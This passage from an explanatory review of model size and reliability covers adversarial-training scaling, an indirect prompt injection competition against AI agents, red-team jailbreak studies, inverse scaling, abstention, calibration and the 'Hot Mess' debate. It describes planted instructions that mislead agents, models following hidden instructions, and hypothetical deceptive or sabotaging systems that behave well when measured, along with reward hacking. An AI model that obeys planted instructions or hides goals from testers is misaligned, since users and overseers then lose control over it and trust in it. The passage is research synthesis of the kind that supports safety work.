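Developers can defend a model with adversarial training, in which they attack the model, add the attacked inputs to its training data with the right answers, and repeat. On several of the tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round took more.

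Howe and colleagues worked out how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's compute against the defender's on logarithmic axes and fitted a line for each model size. If a line's slope is s, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the compute the attacker needs by 2^s.

With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubles their compute, the attacker needs 1.41 times as much as before to keep the success rate at 2%. If the attacker also doubles, the success rate rises above 2%. The table extends this to ten doublings on each side, which multiplies both budgets by 1,024. The slopes are invented for illustration.

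| Slope | Growth in the compute the attacker needs | Attacker's budget, relative to what is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 256 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 1,024 times | Exactly enough |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times | A quarter |

The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so any lead the defender has will shrink if both sides keep doubling their compute. This doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending, because the attack figure covers a single input, while the defender trains once to protect every input.

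The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, which required more attack compute for the same amount of defence. If that trend continues, attacks on sufficiently large models will eventually cost more than the defence does. The prediction is plausible for a known attack on a classifier, but several things make it hard to extend further:

- The largest Pythia model had only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest, so its line rests on few points.
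- The defender trained against the same attack that the researchers then used in the test. Against unfamiliar attacks, the slope was worse for the defender. Larger models coped better when the added text moved a little way from the end of the input, but no size reliably coped when it moved to the beginning.
- The defence figure leaves out pretraining. A developer who buys robustness by building a larger model pays for that too, although most would build it anyway for other reasons.

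Better defences could also shift the balance towards defenders. The study tested only adversarial training, while commercial developers often add filters that check inputs and outputs.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses the same data to measure how much defence compute it takes to bring attack success down to 10% and keep it there. On the film reviews, this compute grew with model size to the power of 0.35, so a model ten times larger needed about 2.2 times as much defence compute, but ten times as much pretraining compute. The exponent is a rough estimate, but even the wider of its two uncertainty ranges stops at 0.68, well below 1. Larger models therefore needed more defence compute in absolute terms, but less relative to their pretraining compute. In the spam tests, training on the random-token attack did not reach the 10% target at any model size, so the result depends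 on the defender having a strong attack to train on.

### Newer and larger models

Studies of more recent models have not found a consistent benefit from size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models from one developer, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Reward models grade other models' answers during training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as size increased.

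*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that size does not predict how well models resist automated attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It tested ten models with 12 billion to about a trillion parameters, and the attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time against the smallest model and two of the largest. But success rates this close to 100% cannot show whether size makes a difference, and the models came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. The number of queries per success would be a better measure, since attacks on the more resistant models took 13,000 to 24,000 queries for 100 harmful requests.

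A public competition avoided that ceiling. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had 464 people try to mislead AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (This is a share of all attempts, so it isn't comparable with the rates from Howe and colleagues.)

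Models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions were slightly more robust. The correlation between science score and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the pattern is only indirect evidence that size helps. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability, which fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models did better after safety training. Reasoning before answering may also matter, but that would be an effect of reasoning compute, not size.

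Later models remain vulnerable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful aims. The most effective kind of attack achieved 8.5% of these aims against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The figures don't show that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5, because the researchers attacked the two with different models. None of these studies varies size, attack budget and defence budget together on a frontier model, so it remains untested whether the gap narrows in frontier models as it did in the Pythia results.

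### Worst cases and ordinary use

A successful search proves that a failure exists but does not show how often it happens, because the program chose the input for its bad result. The attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review it had first classified correctly. On ordinary reviews, that model was still right at least 86% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the largest. The gap between the two models was roughly ten points on ordinary reviews and about 80 under attack.

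Assessing accidental disturbances also requires knowing how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing for aircraft accounts for this, but the Illinois version treats every sensor loss as equally likely. It can therefore find harmful combinations of faults but can't rank them by how much they matter on the road.

An input's rarity in ordinary traffic offers little protection against an attacker, who chooses the input and can try again. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. But the risk is rarely the same for every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the competition, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. If the attempts had been divided equally and each had a 0.5% chance of success, about 7 of the 37 scenarios would have had no successful attacks. In fact 24 had none, so the successful attacks were concentrated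 in a minority of scenarios.

The competition's rates are also higher than real attackers could expect from a single message, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Attackers who can adapt over several exchanges, which the rules did not allow, could exceed these rates.

Unlike a series of random tests with no failures, a search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Lee and colleagues note that methods of this type generally can't prove that failures are absent. A longer search or a better scoring rule might still find one, so a developer who reports finding no failures should also report the search method and budget.

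## Right answers, wrong answers and refusals across model sizes

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. Larger models usually give more right answers, but they can also give more wrong ones if they decline less often.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest, with a $250,000 prize pool, to find tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. Its organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, received 99 submissions and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000 (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Entrants could not access some of these models, which made it harder to design a task around one model family's quirks. Eleven tasks won third prizes, but none won a higher prize, partly because none showed convincingly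 that the failure would matter in real use.

One winner, Memo Trap, asks the model for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and gives the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". In most model families, larger models picked "fonder" more often, probably because they had memorised the proverb more firmly.

In Hindsight Neglect, another winner, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The right answer is that he should not have played, since the bet loses $46.70 on average. But the prompt starts with ten solved examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet to lose. Small models scored at about chance. Many larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned from the examples that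 a bet is good if it wins.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for such declines:

- **Strong priors.** Memorised text outweighs the instructions in the prompt, as in Memo Trap.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model copies mistakes that are common in human writing, such as faulty logic.
- **A distractor task.** An easier task resembles the real one. Asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon, a model may answer as if the "not" were missing.
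- **Misleading examples.** The solved examples in the prompt are correct but also fit a wrong rule, as in Hindsight Neglect.

Some of the declines reversed at larger sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and nearly five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, rose on one, and fell and then rose again on the other six. Wei and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the decline on the four tasks where performance had kept falling.

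Even after a reversal, the largest model can do poorly. On four of the six tasks, including Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect but scored lower on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. Trends can also reverse for the worse. On a task that required models to ignore instructions hidden in a text, performance improved with size and then declined, as the models became better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

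A small model's high score isn't always a sign of ability. In the contest's logic task, the right answer was always "yes", and small models scored near 100% while larger ones scored near 0%. A model that habitually said "yes" would get full marks without using any logic. The contest rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models did worse, so its results show that such declines can happen but not how common they are.

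### Zhou and colleagues' test of 32 models

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience, all released between 2020 and 2023. Some were raw models, which had only gone through pretraining. The others had further training to follow instructions or act as chat assistants.

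| Task set | What the model has to do | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | A less well-known city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings of difficulty |
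| Transformations | Edit or reformat schedules, lists and other text | Longer text and more changes |

The researchers rated each kind of difficulty on a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people who would fail according to a survey. Unscrambling "efe" into "fee" rates 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" rates 50. They asked the models every question in 15 natural wordings, at temperature zero. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covers refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

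Larger models and models with further training gave more correct answers. The models with further training were also more stable when the wording changed, although their answers to some questions still depended on it.

Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, so a user can partly predict where a model will fail. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, after adjusting for guessing in the science set. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

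As models grew and received further training, they mostly gave incorrect answers where they had earlier avoided answering. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty, so the models gave little warning when a question was beyond them. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, and people often accepted wrong ones. Their checks made up for the models' errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

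### A measure that can rise as accuracy rises

Zhou and colleagues measure how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly. They divide the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect and avoidant answers. The table shows this measure for three invented models, each asked 100 questions.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Avoidant | 50 | 5 | 1 |
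| Incorrect | 30 | 35 | 19 |
| Incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect) | 38% | 88% | 95% |
| Incorrect / (correct + incorrect) | 60% | 37% | 19% |

The medium model is three times as accurate as the small one but also gives more wrong answers. The large model gives far fewer wrong answers than the medium one, but it scores worse on the measure because it almost never declines to answer.

The last row shows the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which falls throughout. A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs that figure. Zhou and colleagues' measure is more useful for judging whether a model will decline questions it can't answer correctly. An operator who has to deal with the damage from errors may care most about the number of wrong answers, which rises and then falls.

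In the real data, the number of wrong answers did not fall as training compute grew, and it rose considerably among raw models. The result is therefore more than a side effect of the measure. It resembles the step from the small model to the medium one.

### How much of the decline is due to size

Zhou and colleagues note that raw models often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so the word "avoidant" makes them sound more careful than they were. Larger raw models more often produce something that looks like an answer, and some of those answers are wrong. Part of the increase in wrong answers therefore comes from larger models producing answers where smaller ones produced unusable text, which at least doesn't mislead users. Among models with further training, more of the avoidant responses were statements that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, though not consistently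 enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance.

Avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, but text-davinci-003 had both 500 times as many parameters and a different kind of training. To separate the effects of size and training, Zhou and colleagues compared raw and further-trained versions of models with the same pretraining, at three sizes of LLaMA-2 and six of BLOOM. The further-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers.

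The study is therefore strong evidence that the instruction training of 2022 and 2023 replaced non-answers with wrong answers, and weaker evidence that increasing model size did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused the problem by rewarding high benchmark scores and penalising answers that sounded uncertain, and that different training could fix it.

The study also left out reasoning models. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from four Spanish academics when the study came out. Josep Curto called the study rigorous but noted that the participants were not experts. Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought OpenAI's new reasoning model o1 might reduce some of the problems, and doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long additions. Pablo Haya noted that the journal had received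 the paper in June 2023, over a year before publishing it. When he tried o1-preview on examples from the paper that GPT-4 had failed, it did much better. Teodoro Calonge said the findings confirmed what he already suspected.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in an online collection of examples that the problems persisted in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. O1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The two o1 models also spent from 50 to more than 140 seconds on some very hard questions and then answered wrongly instead of giving up.

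Neither check gives an error rate. Haya used questions that an older model had failed, so a different model was likely to do better on them even if it was no better overall. Zhou and colleagues picked out failures by the newer models, which shows that such failures exist but not how often they happen. They describe their examples as anecdotal.

### Abstention in newer models

Later studies tested abstention more directly, with questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions in total. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average. This is a good comparison of sizes because the models come from the same generation. However, the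 automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 88% of a sample, so a small effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models about things that don't exist, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They made up more than 62,000 names for these things by recombining parts of real names and discarding any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion, larger models were often no better at abstaining than smaller ones.

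Models from different developers could differ greatly in how often they answered as if an invented thing existed. Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 73.3% of the time. But models that abstained more on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate partly reflects a general reluctance to answer. Some of the invented names are also debatable. The drug levamisole can damage the skin, so a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" isn't clearly making things up.

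*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B abstained more than the larger Llama 3.3 70B on every dataset tested. The two models come from different releases, so differences in training as well as size may explain this. Larger models in the study were better at sticking to a right answer under pressure, but not consistently better at sticking to a decision to abstain.

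Size may have little effect because abstention depends on both how well a model can tell what it knows and how unsure it has to be before it declines. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured that threshold in Gemma 3 27B. Without any instruction about when to abstain, the model was more likely to answer than to decline when its confidence was above about 39%. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, that threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost 0.63 points and a correct one earned 1. Two models with the same knowledge could abstain at very different rates if their training had given them different thresholds.

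More abstention isn't always better. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models often chose "Unknown" on true-or-false questions that did have an answer. In 66% of these cases they chose it all three times, compared with the 8% expected by chance, so the choice was not random. The tendency emerged with instruction training and weakened in larger models. Users would therefore not want some of the abstention that disappears with size.

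### Knowledge tests from 2025 and 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions in *AA-Omniscience*, a test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. They told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which is almost the same measure that Zhou and colleagues used. Among models with published weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

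Two later versions of Artificial Analysis' public results, *AA-Omniscience* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, cover newer models. The table combines the published figures with others calculated from them. Its last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
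| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but when they answered, the two models were about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku had less knowledge and declined to answer more often. It gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5 and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

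Claude Fable 5.2 is much more reliable than GPT-5 on every measure in the table, even though the newer version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. But when it doesn't give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Users will see few wrong answers from it, mostly because it answers so many questions correctly.

Some of the largest and smallest models have very low hallucination rates. On the current test, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone, has a rate of 8%. On the earlier version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

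### Confidence and model size

Instead of declining, a model can give an answer and state how confident it is. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested whether users could rely on such statements to decide which answers to accept. They calculate a Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) in two steps:

1. Pick a threshold t and accept an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least t. Then score it by Kalai and colleagues' rule: 1 point for a right answer, −t / (1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for a rejected one.
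2. Average the result over every threshold from 0 to 1.

If the stated confidence is s, the average score is s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.19 points at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. A model gets the best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.23 points when the model states 60%, −0.02 when it states 90% and −0.85 when it states 99%.

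Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Larger models tended to score higher, with many exceptions. Among the three Mistral models, all from one developer, scores also tended to rise with size, but not always.

| Mistral model | SimpleQA: accuracy, BAS | MedQA: accuracy, BAS | AIME: accuracy, BAS |
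|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.9%, −1.63 | 80.0%, 0.47 | 5.0%, −1.68 |
| Medium | 20.2%, −1.26 | 84.8%, 0.57 | 30.0%, −1.42 |
| Large | 28.7%, −1.09 | 75.3%, 0.51 | 43.3%, −0.31 |

The score improves with size on SimpleQA and AIME but hardly changes on MedQA. All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so each would have done better by stating zero confidence every time. GPT-4o was the clearest exception to the trend. On AIME it was more accurate than Mistral Small (11.7% versus 5.0%) but scored −5.06, because it was extremely confident in its wrong answers.

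Part of the improvement comes from accuracy alone, since a model that makes fewer errors incurs fewer penalties. On SimpleQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 83 points for Mistral Small, 69 for Medium and 64 for Large. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, the three models' average stated confidence was between 89% and 94%. The larger models were no less confident than the smallest, but their confidence was more reliable because they were right more often.

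Simple changes had a greater effect than size. Asking Llama 3.3 70B for three possible answers with a probability for each raised its SimpleQA score from −2.97 to −0.25. The researchers also corrected its stated confidence using questions with known answers, which raised the score to 0.02. In a similar test on another model, 50 to 100 questions produced most of the improvement.

But a score of 0.02 is about what Llama would get by stating its average accuracy, 19%, on every question. The correction removed the overconfidence but did little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. That would require a model whose confidence better matches whether each answer is correct, and the SimpleQA results give little sign that size alone provides this.

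### Errors on easy questions

Zhou and colleagues' other main finding, that models fail at easy questions, also held for later models. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested every problem of a given kind in order of size until the model made a mistake. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which it makes no errors. GPT-5.2 was wrong about whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. It accepted a string of eleven brackets as balanced, which is impossible with an odd number. It also gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

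In multiplication, though, GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products of two numbers from 1 to 126 right and first failed at 127. It had to reply with only the answer and could not use tools, so the test was harsher than normal use. Even the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 often misjudged brackets.

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models tended to have a wider error-free range. The first column of results is based on a single wording, and the second is an average over five wordings.

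| Qwen2.5 model | Zero-error horizon, one wording | Average of five wordings | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0 | 3.4 | 55.0% |
| 1.5B | 20 | 15.2 | 75.9% |
| 3B | 15 | 12.0 | 79.3% |
| 7B | 22 | 21.8 | 93.2% |
| 14B | 26 | 36.4 | 97.1% |
| 32B | 33 | 35.6 | 98.6% |
| 72B | 42 | 42.0 | 98.6% |

The smallest model failed at 1 × 1, answering 2. The two largest were equally accurate up to 99 × 99, but the 72B model went further before its first error. The horizon depends only on that first error, so it can change a lot with the wording. Sato advises testing several wordings and using the lowest result for safety-critical work.

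Current models still make errors on easy tasks, but the clearest evidence, such as the low counting scores in *HumanSightBench*, comes from tasks with pictures. On text, Sato's results and Zhou and colleagues' examples cover models only up to GPT-5.2, which is now a year old, so they don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would fail at a short anagram or a three-digit multiplication.

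## Inconsistent errors and chains of errors across model sizes

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether it repeats the same mistake or whether one mistake leads to another. Users need to know both. Rerunning a model can expose mistakes it makes only sometimes, but not those it makes every time. And if false claims come in chains, a correct opening is weak evidence that the rest of an answer is correct.

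### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, which captures mistakes that recur. Variance is how far individual runs differ from that average. If error is measured as squared distance from the right answer, total error equals bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question is A, and a model picks A in 20% of runs and B in 80%. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance from it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the model's total error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and the remaining 0.32 is variance.

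Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, which for this model is 20%. The table compares it with three other invented models.

| Runs choosing A (right), B, C, D | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 20%, 80%, 0%, 0% | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 80%, 20%, 0%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

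The last model makes a quarter as many errors as the second, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors that remain, not their number. Few people would call the last model erratic, since it is right in four runs out of five. Random guessing has an error-incoherence of only 50%, because a guesser's average answer is also wrong.

Splitting the error into bias and variance shows how much averaging can help. Averaging 32 runs divides the variance by 32 but does not change the bias. It would cut the last model's error from 0.40 to 0.09, but the second model's only from 1.60 to 1.29.

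### Error-incoherence by reasoning length and model size

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how this split changes with reasoning length and model size. Textbook accounts of variance usually imagine training a model again and again. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and repeated the same task, mostly on three kinds of test:

- Multiple choice: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.
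- Programming: SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software. The error depends on which automatic tests its code passes.
- Safety questionnaires: questions about, for instance, whether the model would accept changes to its goals, scored against the answer that safety researchers want.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Each answered every question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, each model did three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. In a check with 100 runs of o3-mini, overall bias and variance settled at around 30 runs, though the figures for a single question may not. The headline results use Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance, but the two gave similar trends.

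Across all the models and kinds of test, errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. On SWE-bench, they were also less consistent when models took more actions. In an example the researchers picked for its inconsistency, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every run.

Model size had a less regular effect on error-incoherence than reasoning length did, and predicted it less well. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Gemma 3 showed much the same pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

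Ordinary improvement can produce both trends. The next table shows results for two invented models on 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. When a model answers a question correctly in half its runs, it picks the same wrong option in the other half.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Accuracy | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, small model | 80 | 15 | 5 | 87.5% | 30% |
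| Easy questions, large model | 94 | 1 | 5 | 94.5% | 5% |
| Hard questions, small model | 0 | 20 | 80 | 10% | 6% |
| Hard questions, large model | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50% | 20% |

The large model consistently gets right the easy questions that the smaller model got right only some of the time, so nearly all its remaining errors on easy questions are consistent. It also sometimes answers correctly many hard questions that the smaller model always got wrong, which raises error-incoherence. A user who can check answers would prefer these occasional successes to constant failure.

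Mislabelled questions may strengthen the trend on easy questions. A model that always answers such a question correctly is scored as consistently wrong, and these cases make up a larger share of the measured errors as real errors disappear. Hägele and colleagues assume that their tests contain no wrong labels.

They also tested averaging, using 320 runs of o4-mini on each GPQA question. As the theory predicts, averaging up to 32 runs reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs and did not change bias. Averaging works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but usually not for agents, because they often can't undo their actions.

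### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), which describes a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. A standard optimizer produced 20,000 paths through the bowl. Networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned from these paths to predict the next step as a string of digits. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

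Here bias is the distance from the average end point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance is the spread of the end points around their average. Larger networks got closer to the bottom overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

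In this experiment, however, variance measures how errors differ between starting points, while in the multiple-choice results it measures how they differ on the same question. The networks always picked the most likely token, so two runs from the same starting point would end in the same place. A network could therefore make the same mistake every time it started from a given point and still show high variance.

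### What inconsistent errors imply about goals

Many AI safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which a capable system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The errors of such a system should be mostly bias, meaning that they consistently go in the same direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent systems tend to be a "hot mess", whose behaviour serves no single goal. His evidence included a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. Because the survey recorded the judgements of only 11 people, it is at most evidence about how people perceive intelligence and coherence.

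Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, take their experiments as further support. They expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, since a capable model would then learn to pursue it consistently. They therefore want relatively more research on badly chosen training goals and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

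This inference drew several objections on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A system with tiny errors could score close to 100% if its bias is much smaller than its variance, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would score zero. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model. He thinks a high score would still be good news even when errors are tiny, because any unintended goal would differ between runs and be less likely to add up to a sustained plan.

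RobertM also disputes the trend with size, because in most of the experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller ones'. With Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein counts settings instead, and notes that inconsistency rose with intelligence in two of the three. But those two are the survey and the imitation optimizer. The third, where results were mixed, is the only one that compares real language models of different sizes. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with size "inconsistent" and describe the effect of reasoning length as their most robust finding.

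The models are also small. The largest Qwen3 model in the size comparison has 32 billion parameters, and the largest imitation optimizer has 5 million. RobertM argues that a small network misses the bottom of the bowl because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it is aiming somewhere else, so its bias has little to do with misalignment. Sohl-Dickstein replies that trends in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts measurements more than thought experiments. That is a fair reason to study small models but a weak one to extend this trend to larger models, because the trend changes direction with the difficulty of the question and is noisy on the hardest questions.

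Error-incoherence also depends on what a test treats as the right outcome. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player picks each move a third of the time, and a test that expected one particular move would count most of those moves as errors. An agent that always aimed to sabotage software might introduce a different bug on every run. On SWE-bench, its errors would count mostly as variance, although its goal never changed.

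RobertM adds that a deceptive system could behave well as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would show up as bias, since it would reliably cause an outcome its developers did not want. That is true if the test records that outcome and the system acts on its goal during the test. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that using tests with well-defined right answers limits what they can measure about hidden goals.

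Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting each question's runs at the median reasoning length. Errors were much less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that this control is not enough. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. A model may also reason longer when its first idea has failed, which is when it is least sure of the answer.

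A comparison in which the researchers varied the length themselves supports the same conclusion. When they raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. A bigger budget may also give a model more chances to correct itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, the result makes it unlikely that longer reasoning alone makes errors less consistent.

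Criticism changed how Hägele and colleagues present their work. In a reply to RobertM, one author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The author also suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term than "coherence", which can also refer to making few errors or to making similar errors within one run. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

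A further critique, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### False claims in long answers

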